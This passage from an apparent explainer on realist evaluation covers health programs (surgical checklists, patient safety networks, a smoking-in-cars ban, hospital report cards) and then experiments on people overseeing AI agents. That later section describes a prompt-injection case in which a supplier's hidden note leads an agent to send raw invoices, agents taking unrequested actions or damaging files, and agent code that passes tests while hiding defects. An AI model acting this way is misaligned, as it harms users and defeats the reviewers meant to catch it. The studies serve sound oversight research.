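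Two CMO configurations would fit these responses. In the first, senior doctors and nurses trust the figures and agree that infections are a problem (C), so a high rate shocks staff into changing how they work (M), and infections fall (O). In the second, staff distrust the figures (C) and explain a high rate away (M), so practice stays the same (O). Dixon-Woods and colleagues did not test such configurations on new units. They sorted units by how much credit staff gave the program, not by measured improvement, and they could not verify the infection rates units gave them. One of the four researchers, Julian Bion, had also been the program's senior clinical lead.

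The English results fit the Michigan theory, since most of the supposed mechanisms were missing and the program had little detectable effect. But they also fit the simpler explanation that English units had less room to improve. Those units began with half of Michigan's infection rate and already followed most of the recommended practices, so even an exact copy of the Michigan program might have added little. England also reached almost the same final rate without the workshops or the sense of a shared movement, so hospitals can achieve low rates in other ways. A fairer test would give the cart, the checklist and the figures to units with equally high infection rates, but bring only half of those units together with their peers.

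### The surgical checklist

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the surgical team confirms aloud at three points: before the anesthetic, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the room. Team members introduce themselves by name and role, for example, and confirm that the patient has had antibiotics within the past hour. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared patients treated before and after eight hospitals introduced the checklist. The hospitals were in Toronto, Seattle, London, Auckland, Amman, New Delhi, Manila and Ifakara, Tanzania.

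Hospitals around the world quickly adopted the checklist. From July 2010, the health ministry in Ontario, Canada, required hospitals to report publicly how often they used one. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) made a similar comparison in 101 hospitals.

| | Eight hospitals | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Operations before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
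| Deaths | 1.5% → 0.8% | 0.71% → 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% → 7.0% | 3.86% → 3.82% |
| Support for staff | A local leader, training and a full-time data collector at each hospital | Materials and usually some local training, but no required team training |

Deaths fell by nearly half in the first study, whereas neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. The checklist may still have helped in Ontario, where the 95 percent confidence interval for the odds of death runs from 20 percent lower to 3 percent higher. That range includes a worthwhile benefit, but nothing close to a halving.

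### Why Ontario did not repeat the first result

The first study may have overstated the effect. It had no comparison hospitals, and its hospitals had agreed to take part, with their managers' support. Staff also knew about the research, and people often work more carefully when they know that somebody is watching (the Hawthorne effect). Haynes and colleagues found an improvement even after allowing for whether a data collector was in the operating room, but staff knew about the study either way. The Ontario study was also a before-and-after comparison, so its design was no stronger in that respect. But it covered nearly every hospital in the province that performed surgery, whether or not the hospital was keen.

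To check whether teams forgot fewer steps, the obvious explanation for the first result, Haynes and colleagues recorded six safety measures, such as timely antibiotics and a sponge count at the end of the operation. Their figures for each hospital do not follow the pattern one would expect if this explanation were right.

| Hospital | Patients who received all six measures | Patients who received timely antibiotics | Patients with complications |
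|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% → 94% | 98% → 97% | 11.6% → 7.0% |
| 2 | 4% → 55% | 57% → 77% | 7.8% → 6.3% |
| 3 | 31% → 51% | 84% → 88% | 13.5% → 9.7% |
| 4 | 67% → 64% | 80% → 82% | 7.5% → 5.5% |
| 5 | 0% → 0% | 30% → 96% | 21.4% → 5.5% |
| 6 | 1% → 18% | 25% → 51% | 10.1% → 9.7% |
| 7 | 47% → 92% | 43% → 92% | 12.4% → 8.0% |
| 8 | 0% → 52% | 18% → 78% | 6.1% → 3.6% |

In hospitals 1, 4 and 5, complications fell even though the share of patients who received all six measures did not rise. The drop at hospital 5 is easy to explain, because far more patients got their antibiotics on time and surgical wound infections fell from 20.5 to 3.6 percent. But hospital 1 was already giving nearly everyone antibiotics on time. Its teams may have communicated better after the introductions and briefings, which the researchers could not measure, or its complications might have fallen anyway. With only a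 few hundred patients per hospital in each period, some of these differences are also due to chance.

Another explanation is that staff in Ontario ticked the boxes without doing the checks. Hospitals there reported compliance of 98 percent or more from mid-2010 onward. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* reports that Lucian Leape, a patient safety researcher at Harvard, doubts such figures. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where teams fully completed the checklist in only 39 percent of operations after it became mandatory. English units had likewise treated the catheter checklist as a form to fill in afterward. AI developers may also comply with rules only on paper.

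The Dutch study seems to support this explanation, since the odds of death fell by 77 percent where teams completed the whole checklist and did not fall where they completed only part of it. But teams are more likely to finish a checklist when an operation is going smoothly, so patients with complete checklists may already have been at lower risk. Urbach and colleagues compared early and late adopters to check whether enthusiasm mattered, and found no difference in effect. This is only slight evidence against box-ticking, because a hospital can adopt a checklist early and still use it carelessly. Nobody observed enough operations across Ontario to settle the question.

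Too little time is a weaker explanation. Urbach and colleagues began counting three months after each hospital started using the checklist, and longer and shorter periods gave similar results. The eight hospitals in the first study resumed counting in the first week of checklist use and still saw a large fall. Teamwork might take years to change, in which case it could not explain the first study's quick success.

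Low starting risk doesn't explain much either. Ontario's figures included many minor operations, and about 60 percent of the patients went home the same day, so there were fewer deaths to prevent. But with more than 100,000 operations in each period, halving the risk would have meant some 380 fewer deaths, which the researchers could hardly have missed. Among emergency patients, who were at much higher risk, the death rate fell from 4.51 to 4.12 percent, a drop of roughly one-twelfth, about the same as for all patients.

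Some supporters of the checklist rejected the Ontario findings. In a response published by Longwoods, Bryce Taylor and other Canadian doctors objected to the study's method and feared that its publication would harm patients. Taylor had co-authored the eight-hospital study and traveled across Canada to help hospitals adopt the checklist. In the subtitle of a 2014 follow-up, *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, the Ontario researchers asked whether the checklist was "Overpromised or Underdelivered".

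Realist work has mostly addressed the second possibility. In *Implementation of safety checklists in surgery*, Gillespie and Marshall (2015) used realist synthesis to study how to get surgical teams to use checklists. They took the benefits as established and asked why adherence was uneven. This is the right question if Ontario's teams were marking items complete without doing the checks, but a review of how to raise adherence cannot show how many deaths better adherence would prevent.

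*Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* (2016), a review of 25 studies, distinguishes two ways the checklist might work. It can directly prompt a specific step, such as giving antibiotics, or it can indirectly improve how a team communicates. The direct mechanism works only in a hospital that often misses the step, as hospital 5 did. The indirect one probably works only if the team takes the conversation seriously. Apart from the eight-hospital study, the studies that Urbach and colleagues list as showing large effects had added team training or a much broader set of checklists. The most plausible explanation for the difference is that the first result was overstated and that many Ontario teams had little need of the checklist or did not use it properly. But nobody measured those two conditions in Ontario, so this explanation is also a theory formed after the result was known.

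### Testing the explanation somewhere else

Each of these explanations leads to a different prediction, which evaluators could test at other hospitals. If box-ticking explains the Ontario result, outcomes should improve where observers hear teams discuss the items, but not where a nurse fills in the form alone. If the checklist helps by prompting steps that teams would otherwise miss, the hospitals that most often give antibiotics late should gain the most. If the Hawthorne effect produced the first result, the gains should fade after the researchers leave, even if teams keep using the checklist.

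Evaluators would also need to separate any improvement from the background trend. The English catheter program offers two ways to do this: starting hospitals at different times and tracking an outcome that the program does not target. Ontario's hospitals adopted the checklist at different times, between June 2008 and September 2010. In principle, researchers could have compared early adopters with hospitals that had not yet started, though 37 of the 101 began in the same month.

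## Health policies studied with realist methods

A later English program gave hospitals more say in what to improve than Matching Michigan had. After an inquiry into avoidable deaths at Mid-Staffordshire Hospital, the government asked Don Berwick, an American patient safety expert, to chair an advisory group. The group proposed regional networks called Patient Safety Collaboratives, in which staff from hospitals and other health services would learn how to make care safer and try changes in their own teams. The National Health Service (NHS) ran 15 of these networks from 2014.

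### Better practice without better figures

*The Patient Safety Collaborative Evaluation Study (The PiSCES Study)* (2019) compared the mechanisms, contexts and outcomes of the collaboratives, combining realist terms with ordinary surveys and statistics. The evaluators looked at all 15 networks and studied three closely. They held 61 interviews and analyzed national figures on hospital deaths, incident reports, patient satisfaction and staff opinion. They also had safety culture survey results from 72 sites, but only six had repeated the survey by the end of the study.

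Clinical teams in the places the evaluators visited had changed how they worked. More professions took part, and teams had begun to collect data on their own practice, test changes and adjust them based on the results. Some worked on preventing falls, for example, and others on redesigning a patient's route through treatment. But the evaluators found no significant change in the national figures by early 2018 that they could attribute to the collaboratives alone. Staff opinion had improved, but it had started improving before the collaboratives existed.

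The planners had expected a stronger safety culture to produce safer practice. In the six teams that repeated the survey, practice changed while most of the culture scores did not. The survey covered exactly the teams involved, so the evaluators could not explain this by saying it had included too many people. They suggested that a better culture may be as much a result of new working practices as a cause of them. If so, a hospital should start by giving a team something practical to change. Six teams are too few to settle the matter, but the idea usefully revises the program theory, and the evaluators would not have reached it from a single figure for the program's effect.

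Two CMO configurations summarize much of what the evaluators found. Where managers give staff time and let them adapt a project to local needs (C), staff treat the project as their own and keep adjusting it (M), and working practices change (O). Where a ward is short of staff and has other targets to meet (C), staff who have taken a course see no chance to use it (M), and practice stays the same (O). The evaluators reported many other conditions, which are easier to use when sorted by the step they affect.

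| Step | What helped | What got in the way |
|---|---|---|
| An organization joins | Willing senior managers | Reorganizations and changes of leader |
| A team changes its practice | Trained champions on the board and in the team, time to use new skills, freedom to adapt the project | Staff turnover, shift rotations, conflicting priorities |
| Patients become safer | Routines that keep the new practice going | Too few staff for the demand, tight budgets |
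| Evaluators can detect it | Measurements from the teams that took part | Figures for whole hospitals, and a year of data or less |

The last row may explain why the national figures did not change. Suppose a collaborative works with 3 of a hospital's 60 wards and cuts falls in them by 20 percent. If all the wards start with the same number of falls, the hospital's total drops by 20 × 3/60 = 1 percent, too little to notice among the ordinary ups and downs.

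The evidence does not fully support the evaluators' conclusion that the collaboratives had achieved many of their intended effects, but too locally to show up in national data. The national figures would also have been flat if the program had made no patients safer, and most of the evidence of new practices came from interviews. Records of falls on the participating wards, compared with similar wards elsewhere, could have distinguished a local effect from no effect. The evaluators also lacked the data to work out whether the program was worth its cost.

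They advised the NHS to let the collaboratives continue for longer before judging them. They also warned against imposing the same projects everywhere, and against using the teams' figures to manage performance, because staff would then stop treating the figures as something to learn from, as some had during Matching Michigan. NHS England's *Patient Safety Collaboratives* (2020), an official review, accepted the case for continuity and left the networks with the regional bodies that hosted them. But it recommended clearer national priorities, expected outcomes and indicators, with "periodic oversight and performance management". Neither document settles how much central control works best. The NHS could test this by randomly assigning teams either to choose their own projects or to take on national ones, and measuring the same outcomes in both groups.

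### Six mechanisms in London

In 2009, Trisha Greenhalgh and colleagues published one of the first realist evaluations of a large change program in health care. The program aimed to modernize stroke, kidney and sexual health services in inner London, with about $7.8 million for each service. Over three years, the researchers watched people at work, interviewed them and read their documents. Projects grew out of one another and the program drifted from its original goals, so a checklist of those goals would have missed much of what happened.

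The researchers identified six mechanisms behind the work: joining up services run by different organizations, finding and using evidence, involving patients, helping patients look after themselves, developing the workforce, and widening the range of services. Teams approached each one differently, with mixed success. To develop the workforce, for instance, they recruited people who knew how to change a service, created new roles, improved staff planning, tied training to the needs of the service, and had staff learn from one another.

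Van Belle and colleagues' objection to the plan for the INCLUSIVE trial applies here too, because all six "mechanisms" are things that staff did. Involving patients might improve a clinic because staff hear about a problem they had missed, or because they find it awkward to defend an inconvenient routine with a patient in the room. In the first case a clinic could get the same benefit from a good survey, but in the second it would need patients at the meeting, and a manager can't work out which to arrange from a list of activities.

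Greenhalgh's team returned in 2010 and 2011, after economic trouble and rapid policy changes. Some of the new services were still running, while others had closed or changed greatly. The habits of checking quality and paying attention to what patients wanted had mostly lasted, and some ideas had spread elsewhere. What survived depended partly on whether the people involved still agreed about what patients needed, and on what each stood to gain or lose.

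A health authority could learn from this which conditions to look for before copying one of the projects. An average across three such different services would have been of little use. But the study had no comparison group, so nobody can say how much the services would have improved without the money. Greenhalgh and colleagues said their method could be used to identify conditions that make success more likely, but not to supply a recipe for it.

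### Reviewing a law before it exists

A government cannot evaluate a new law before passing it. Wong, Pawson and Owen (2011) used a realist review to address this problem in *Policy guidance on threats to legislative interventions in public health*. They worked with NICE, the body that advises the NHS on treatments and public health, on a proposal to ban smoking in cars carrying children. Nobody had yet formally evaluated such a ban. Pawson had described the design in *Legislating for Health* before they carried out the review.

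The reviewers first briefly surveyed public health laws, from gun amnesties to food labels, and listed eight ways such a law can fail. They found useful evidence on smoking in cars for only some of these, which they grouped under four headings. Under these headings, for a ban to succeed, smoke in cars must do serious harm, the public must support the ban, no powerful lobby must defeat it, and police must be able to enforce it. They collected 99 studies, and looked for evidence about similar laws where they found none about smoking in cars.

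They tested the first condition by comparing cars with bars, where many countries already banned smoking. Experiments had found that smoking in a car can raise peak levels of fine particles up to a thousandfold, and that levels in cars can match those in smoky bars. Ventilation, such as the open window that opponents of a ban often suggested, lowered particle levels substantially, but not to those of the outside air.

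Support for a ban averaged 71 percent among non-smokers and 59 percent among smokers. The reviewers explained the smokers' support by two mechanisms. Smokers want to protect children, and most regret starting and do not want children to follow them. But opinion surveys can make a law look easier than it is. In one part of Oklahoma, only 13 percent of smokers kept their own cars smoke-free, compared with 67 percent of non-smokers. All the surveys came from rich countries, most of which already had some tobacco controls.

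The reviewers had little direct evidence on lobbying beyond Australia, where the tobacco industry had not opposed such a ban, so they reasoned from the industry's position elsewhere. Tobacco companies say publicly that children should not smoke, and in a 1998 legal settlement the largest ones in the United States agreed not to aim their products at young people. A company that campaigned for the right to smoke beside a child would damage its own case. The reviewers therefore expected little opposition, as long as someone held the companies to those promises.

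Enforcement was the hardest condition to test, because smoking in a car is brief and hard to spot. The reviewers looked instead at laws on using a phone while driving, which police find hard to enforce for the same reason. Roadside observers had measured the share of drivers using phones.

| Place | Before the law | Two to five months after | One to two years after |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 2.3% | 1.1% | 2.1% |
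| Birmingham, England | 1.85% | 0.97% | 1.63% |
| Washington, DC | 6.1% | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| North Carolina | 11.0% | 11.8% | not measured |

The law halved drivers' phone use in New York and Birmingham at first, but most of the drivers who had stopped later started again. The effect of the cameras in Hartlepool had faded similarly. Washington kept more of its improvement, which the reviewers attributed to active policing. A government therefore has to keep paying for patrols and publicity if a law works through fear of being caught.

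Laws on child car seats suggested a different mechanism. In north-east Italy, the share of parents who said they used a seat rose from 75 to 93 percent a year after the law, and parents said they did it to protect the child, regardless of the fine. The reviewers therefore predicted that a ban on smoking with children in the car could work with sustained enforcement, and might even be "self-enforcing" where people care about protecting children. This prediction was bold given the evidence, because the Italian figures were self-reported, and in California, where inspectors observed seat use directly, it had risen only from 6 to 11 percent.

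### What happened after the ban

England and Wales banned smoking in cars carrying anyone under 18 in October 2015, and Scotland followed in December 2016. Laverty, Hone and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of banning smoking in cars with children*, used the gap between the two dates. Among English children aged 13 to 15, the share who were regularly in a car with someone smoking fell from 5.9 percent in 2014 to 1.6 percent in 2016. In Scotland it fell from 2.2 to 1.3 percent. Subtracting the Scottish change from the English one gives

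(5.9 − 1.6) − (2.2 − 1.3) = 3.4 percentage points

Their own estimate, adjusted for age, sex and deprivation, was a drop of 4.1 points, or 72 percent. But the Scottish comparison is weak, because those two percentages amount to about six children in 2014 and three in 2016, and the two countries' surveys asked different questions.

In *Smoke-free vehicles*, Laverty, Filippidis and colleagues (2021) used a better source, a yearly survey of nearly 14,000 children in England, Wales and Scotland that ran from 2013 to 2020, and found a much smaller effect. When the ban took effect, the odds that a child was ever in a car with someone smoking fell by 22 percent more than the existing trend would predict (95 percent confidence interval 4 to 37 percent). They cite similar estimates of 26 percent from Canada and 23 percent from another English study by Faber and colleagues, though the Faber estimate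 was too imprecise to rule out no effect.

The longer trend makes the result harder to interpret. The odds were already falling by 14 percent a year before the ban, and stopped falling after it. Two more years at the old rate would have lowered them by 26 percent (1 − 0.86² ≈ 0.26), slightly more than the ban did. The decline might have stopped anyway once the parents who were easiest to persuade had given up, but the researchers could not tell because they had only three or four surveys from before each ban.

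These results can also test the prediction about enforcement. Police prosecuted few people, and a newspaper called the law a flop because of it. But the number of prosecutions is a good measure of the law's success only if the law works by punishing drivers. After the ban, exposure did not climb back as phone use had in New York. Laverty, Filippidis and colleagues suggest that the law expressed a new norm, that adults should not smoke around children in cars. This fits the prediction of a self-enforcing law, but nobody asked the drivers why they had stopped.

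The effect also differed between groups. An odds ratio of 1 means that the ban made no difference, and lower figures mean less exposure.

| Group | Odds ratio after the ban (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Aged 11 to 14 | 0.57 (0.42 to 0.77) |
| Aged 15 to 17 | 1.01 (0.75 to 1.36) |
| Girls | 0.60 (0.44 to 0.80) |
| Boys | 1.00 (0.73 to 1.36) |
| Less deprived children | 0.75 (0.56 to 0.98) |
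| More deprived children | 0.83 (0.59 to 1.17) |

The researchers found a statistically significant fall only among younger, female and less deprived children. This is very weak evidence that deprivation matters, because 0.75 and 0.83 are nearly the same and their intervals overlap almost entirely. The gap between the age groups is much larger. If adults obey the law to protect children, they may feel less protective toward a 16-year-old than toward a 12-year-old. Older teenagers may also ride more often with friends who smoke and aren't thinking about protecting anyone. Another possibility is that drivers know police cannot easily tell whether a passenger is 17 or 18. A survey question about who was smoking would help to separate these explanations. None of them explains why the ban seems to have helped girls and not boys.

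When no estimate of the average effect existed, the review showed ministers which objections they could dismiss and which promises they would have to keep, such as paying for enforcement if parents' goodwill proved too weak. It could not predict how much exposure would fall, and estimates made since the ban still range from 22 to 72 percent, partly because the studies measured different things. Wong, who later led the work on reporting standards for realist evaluations, and his colleagues called their framework "work in progress" because they had tried it on only one law.

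### Two reasons to publish hospital scores

Many governments and insurers publish figures on how well hospitals perform. Supporters often assume that patients will use these figures to choose a better hospital, but hospitals might also improve because their managers hate to look bad, even if no patient goes elsewhere. The two mechanisms need different contexts and leave different evidence.

| | Patients choose better hospitals | Hospitals protect their reputation |
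|---|---|---|
| Context | Patients see, understand and trust the scores, and have another hospital within reach | Managers care what colleagues, journalists and local people think |
| Mechanism | Patients avoid hospitals with low scores | Managers are ashamed of a low score, or afraid of one |
| What an evaluator should see | Hospitals with low scores lose patients | Hospitals with low scores try to improve, even where patients have no alternative |

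Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler (2003), in *Does Publicizing Hospital Performance Stimulate Quality Improvement Efforts?*, made a comparison that helps to separate them, though the study was not a realist evaluation. In Wisconsin, 24 hospitals appeared in a public performance report. Another 98 did not; some of these received their own results privately, and the rest received no report. Nine months after the report came out, the researchers counted each hospital's efforts to improve its cardiac and obstetric care.

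The hospitals in the public report were doing more to improve than those given a private one, particularly in areas where they had scored badly. If managers had simply not known about their weaknesses, a private report should have prompted as much work as a public one. Other people seeing the scores must have added to the pressure, unless the 24 hospitals in the public report were keener to improve to begin with. That is possible, because they already belonged to the reporting scheme and were not randomly assigned to the public report.

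The comparison alone does not show whether the managers were thinking of patients or journalists, because both need a public report. Other evidence suggests that the managers were concerned about reputation. A 2000 review by Martin Marshall and colleagues found that patients made little use of such reports, which they often found hard to understand, did not trust or could not get in time. The Wisconsin hospitals had expected the report to affect their public image. In a later study by Hibbard's team, surveys of local people suggested that it had, but the hospitals' shares of patients had not changed significantly.

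Unchanged shares do not completely rule out the first mechanism, because a manager who fears losing patients may improve the hospital before any of them leave. An evaluator could check this by comparing hospitals with and without a nearby competitor. If isolated hospitals respond just as strongly to a bad public score, fear of losing patients cannot be the main reason.

The average effect in Wisconsin would tell a health department that publication leads hospitals to do more. The mechanism would tell it how to publish. A report for patients needs plain language and comparisons between hospitals that they can actually reach. One that works through reputation could be more technical, provided that hospital boards and local newspapers read it. (The same choice arises with the safety frameworks that AI companies publish.)

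The benefit to patients is less certain. Hibbard and colleagues counted efforts to improve, and there is little evidence that hospital report cards in general have made patients healthier. A hospital also has to be able to act on a bad score. The Commonwealth Fund, an American health foundation, reports that groups of doctors in a later Wisconsin scheme improved in many areas, including cholesterol control and breast cancer screening. But the doctors could act on only some of the measures and had to choose among them. A manager who cares only about the score might also neglect what the report leaves out.

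In a 2002 realist synthesis of "naming and shaming", Ray Pawson examined more broadly when public disclosure works. He looked beyond hospitals and compared policies that had only publicity in common, including American laws on notifying neighbors about sex offenders and a British index of the car models stolen most often. All of them depend on an official identifying the right culprit, the public noticing and reacting, and the culprit responding by behaving better. Any of these steps can fail. Car makers had a brand to protect and could fit better locks, whereas a released offender whom the neighbors drive out has no reputation left to save and may move away.

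*Realist review*, a later paper by Pawson, Greenhalgh and two colleagues, sets out the general method for league tables, inspections and other complex policies. Comparing cases as different as car makers and hospitals lets a reviewer see conditions that every hospital might share, which a study of hospitals alone would miss. It also leaves a great deal to the reviewer's judgment, because car makers and hospitals differ in many ways besides how much they value their reputation. The Wisconsin results fit Pawson's account, because hospitals have a reputation to protect and some power to improve. A harder test would be hospitals whose managers, like some of the staff in Matching Michigan, do not believe the figures. Pawson's account predicts that publishing their scores would achieve little until somebody convinced the managers that the figures were right.

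## Experiments on people overseeing AI

People who check an AI system's work have to decide when to believe the system, much as hospital managers decide whether to believe a bad score. In many controlled experiments, researchers have tested how well people do this. None of the experiments below was a realist evaluation, but several suggest context-mechanism-outcome (CMO) configurations.

The largest summary is by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, who pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The AI systems are therefore old by now. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well they did together, nearly always with a person making the final decision. The tasks ranged from classifying images to predicting house prices, so the researchers put every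 result on a common scale called Hedges' g:

g = (mean score together − mean score of the better one alone) / standard deviation of scores

On average, people and AI together did about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than the better of the two alone (Hedges' g = −0.23, 95 percent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). They did better than people alone (g = 0.64), so the AI usually helped the person, but the person often made the AI's results worse.

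The results varied widely. I², the percentage of the variation between results that exceeds what chance would produce, was 97.7 percent. Because I² is a proportion, it can be high even when the real differences are small, but here the differences were large enough to reverse the result. Working together gave a g of +0.46 where people were better than the AI and −0.54 where the AI was better. The average of −0.23 therefore depends heavily on how many experiments of each kind researchers happened to run.

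### Two tasks on one interface

One team kept the interface, participant pool and AI accuracy the same across several tasks, which makes the reversal easier to study. People looked for fake hotel reviews in one task and identified birds in photographs in another.

| Share of correct answers | Fake hotel reviews | Bird images |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 55% | 81% |
| AI alone | 73% | 73% |
| Together | 69% | 90% |

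Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. Some arithmetic shows how much this might matter. Suppose that people and the AI make their mistakes independently, and that people never abandon an answer when both are right. For the hotel reviews, both are right in 0.55 × 0.73 ≈ 0.40 of cases, and exactly one is right in about 0.48. To reach 69 percent together, people must have picked the right side in

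(0.69 − 0.40) / 0.48 ≈ 0.60

of those disagreements. They would have been right in 69 percent of them by always siding with the AI. For the birds, the same calculation gives

(0.90 − 0.59) / 0.36 ≈ 0.86

whereas always backing themselves would have settled only 61 percent correctly. People judging birds knew something about which answer to believe, and people judging hotel reviews apparently did not.

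The assumption that mistakes are independent is strong. *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, a 2026 paper on doctors who use AI for second opinions, argues that a second reader adds safety only if the two readers do not fail on the same cases. A hospital could measure how often their failures overlap before relying on such a check.

Whether the person or the AI performs better alone is a moderator. It predicts whether human review will raise or lower accuracy, but does not establish why. Current models outperform people at many more tasks than the models of 2020 did, so if review still lowers accuracy where the AI is better alone, it will now do so on more tasks than it used to.

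### Learning when to trust the AI

In the pooled results, neither explaining the AI's answers nor telling people how confident the AI was made a significant difference. In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) think this is because most experiments gave people no chance to learn. A typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no outcome feedback (being told the right answer after each case). They re-examined the same 74 papers and sorted the results by whether people got feedback and explanations.

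When people had explanations but no feedback, the effect size (g) was −0.31 (95 percent credible interval −0.48 to −0.11). When they had both, it was 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48). Feedback made no clear difference without explanations. The proposed mechanism is that an explanation draws people's attention to features of a case, and they then learn from feedback which features go with the AI's mistakes. Without feedback, an explanation may just make a wrong answer more persuasive.

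This evidence is weak. Only 10 of the 74 papers included feedback, and the figure for explanations with feedback comes from 24 results. Its interval includes zero, and the interval for the difference between the two figures runs from 0 to 0.94. No experiment randomly assigned feedback, so the experiments that offered it may have differed in other ways. When Berger and colleagues adjusted for each of the earlier moderators in turn, the effect kept the same direction, but they could adjust only for what researchers had recorded.

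Three of the studies had data for individual cases, and in those, participants followed a better-performing AI more closely over time only when they had informative signals. This supports the explanation that people learn from feedback, rather than that feedback makes them more careful from the start, as it might have with the invented review rule.

It also suggests that people who learn to trust a reliable AI system may be unprepared for a rare and serious failure.

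### Why accuracy is the wrong measure for rare harm

Accuracy counts every mistake equally, although blocking a harmless email wastes a minute and approving the deletion of a customer database may put a company out of business. It is also fairly uninformative when harm is rare. If 10 of every 10,000 actions an agent proposes are harmful, a reviewer who approves everything is 99.9 percent accurate, while one who stops 90 percent of the harmful actions and wrongly blocks 2 percent of the safe ones is about 98 percent accurate.

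| | Approves everything | Checks each action |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions stopped | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Safe actions blocked | 0 of 9,990 | about 200 of 9,990 |
| Accuracy | 99.9% | 98.0% |

The useless reviewer has the higher accuracy. If half of the actions were harmful, as in some experiments, that reviewer would score 50 percent and the other 94 percent, and nobody would mistake the useless reviewer for the better one. Experimenters therefore need to report separately how many harmful actions people stop and how many safe ones they let through.

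The two figures also show whether reviewers have become better at telling good work from bad or just stricter. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) examined 4,551 judgments by AI models checking whether work complied with rules. Elaborate records of how the work was done did not make the models miss more errors, but did make some of them reject more correct work, which accuracy alone could not reveal.

An experiment can also miss a benefit if it measures only accuracy. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) found that lessons on an AI's typical errors helped people recognize when to avoid using the AI, though such lessons had not raised accuracy in earlier work. Someone may know that the AI is unreliable on a problem and still be unable to solve it. But recognizing the danger is enough for a reviewer who only has to stop an action and call an expert.

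### Showing reviewers what led to a request

Recent experiments test the kind of review that AI companies rely on, in which an agent asks permission before it acts. A request can look harmless when the harm lies in earlier steps. For example, a user might tell an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but instructions hidden in a supplier's note could lead the agent to copy raw invoices into report.csv and ask to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is allowed and the file name is ordinary, so a reviewer who sees only the request has no reason to refuse.

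In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers review requests like this on one of four screens. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, and half of the requests broke the user's instructions.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 66 of 120 | 110 of 120 | 16 seconds |
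| The exact action | 52 of 120 | 108 of 120 | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 39 of 120 | 105 of 120 | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of what the action would do | 29 of 120 | 103 of 120 | 33 seconds |

Unsafe approvals fell by more than half from the first screen to the last, while safe approvals fell only slightly, so the volunteers had become better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones, not just stricter. Most of the improvement came from giving them the facts. Organizing the same facts around the consequence may have helped further, but the adjusted reduction in unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points, with an interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. It did not help with violations that depended on a chain of steps, where volunteers approved 7 of 30 with each of the last two screens.

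The gain takes time, which many reviewers lack. At 33 seconds each, 300 requests would take nearly three hours, about twice as long as with the short description. The volunteers had only 12 requests to read and knew they were in a study. Hossain and colleagues also tested software that tracked where each file's contents came from and blocked suspicious actions with no human involved. With this software, one agent carried out 6 harmful actions in 120 attempts, down from 52, and completed 100 tasks that involved no attack, down from 104. A company with long queues might get more protection from such software than from a better screen.

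### Why people approve too much

Fatigue is the usual explanation for careless approval, and software practitioners who use agents at work described it in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), saying they clicked through familiar prompts and skipped reviews when short of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of those, users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt had not made clear what the command would do (some reports involved both). These reports cover only failures, so they can't show how often a tired reviewer prevents damage.

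If fatigue were the whole explanation, people should be more careful when asked less often. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three ways to supervise an agent through a simulated day, with 113 participants who did not work in software. The agent proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. One group was asked to approve every action. In the second group, an AI model let some actions through and referred the rest to the participant. The third group wrote rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, saying whether the agent could do each always, never, or only with permission.

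| | Approve every action | AI model screens first | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Unrequested actions approved when the system asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

People did not decide more carefully when they saw fewer prompts. Those who wrote their own rules did worst, even though they had mostly chosen to decide case by case (114 of their 140 rules were "ask"). In this group, 148 unrequested actions went ahead, and a person had approved 133 of them. Perhaps writing rules made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk, much as owners in the invented company left mistakes to the reviewer, but Yan's data do not show whether it did.

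Yan's study has other limitations. Late in recruitment, Yan assigned new participants only to the rules group, so the comparison was not fully random. An unrequested action is also not necessarily harmful. Most people in every group let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, and they may have been glad of the help. Sessions lasted about 11 minutes, which is too short to produce the fatigue people describe after hundreds of prompts, so fatigue could still explain much of what happens at work.

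### Checking without finding the fault

Reviewers can also work hard and still miss the problem. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people with basic Python skills used a coding agent on six small programming tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code passed the automatic tests but contained a defect. In a billing task, for example, the code ignored refunds. Anyone who tried a charge followed by an equal refund would have seen that the balance wasn't zero. After three tasks, the researchers told participants how their solutions had done.

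| Tasks with a hidden defect in which participants … | Before seeing results | After seeing results |
|---|---|---|
| did more than run the required tests | 33 of 36 | 32 of 35 |
| checked a risk specific to the task | 18 of 36 | 22 of 35 |
| produced evidence that exposed the defect | 15 of 36 | 20 of 35 |
| recognized the defect | 11 of 36 | 19 of 35 |
| fixed it | 10 of 36 | 18 of 35 |

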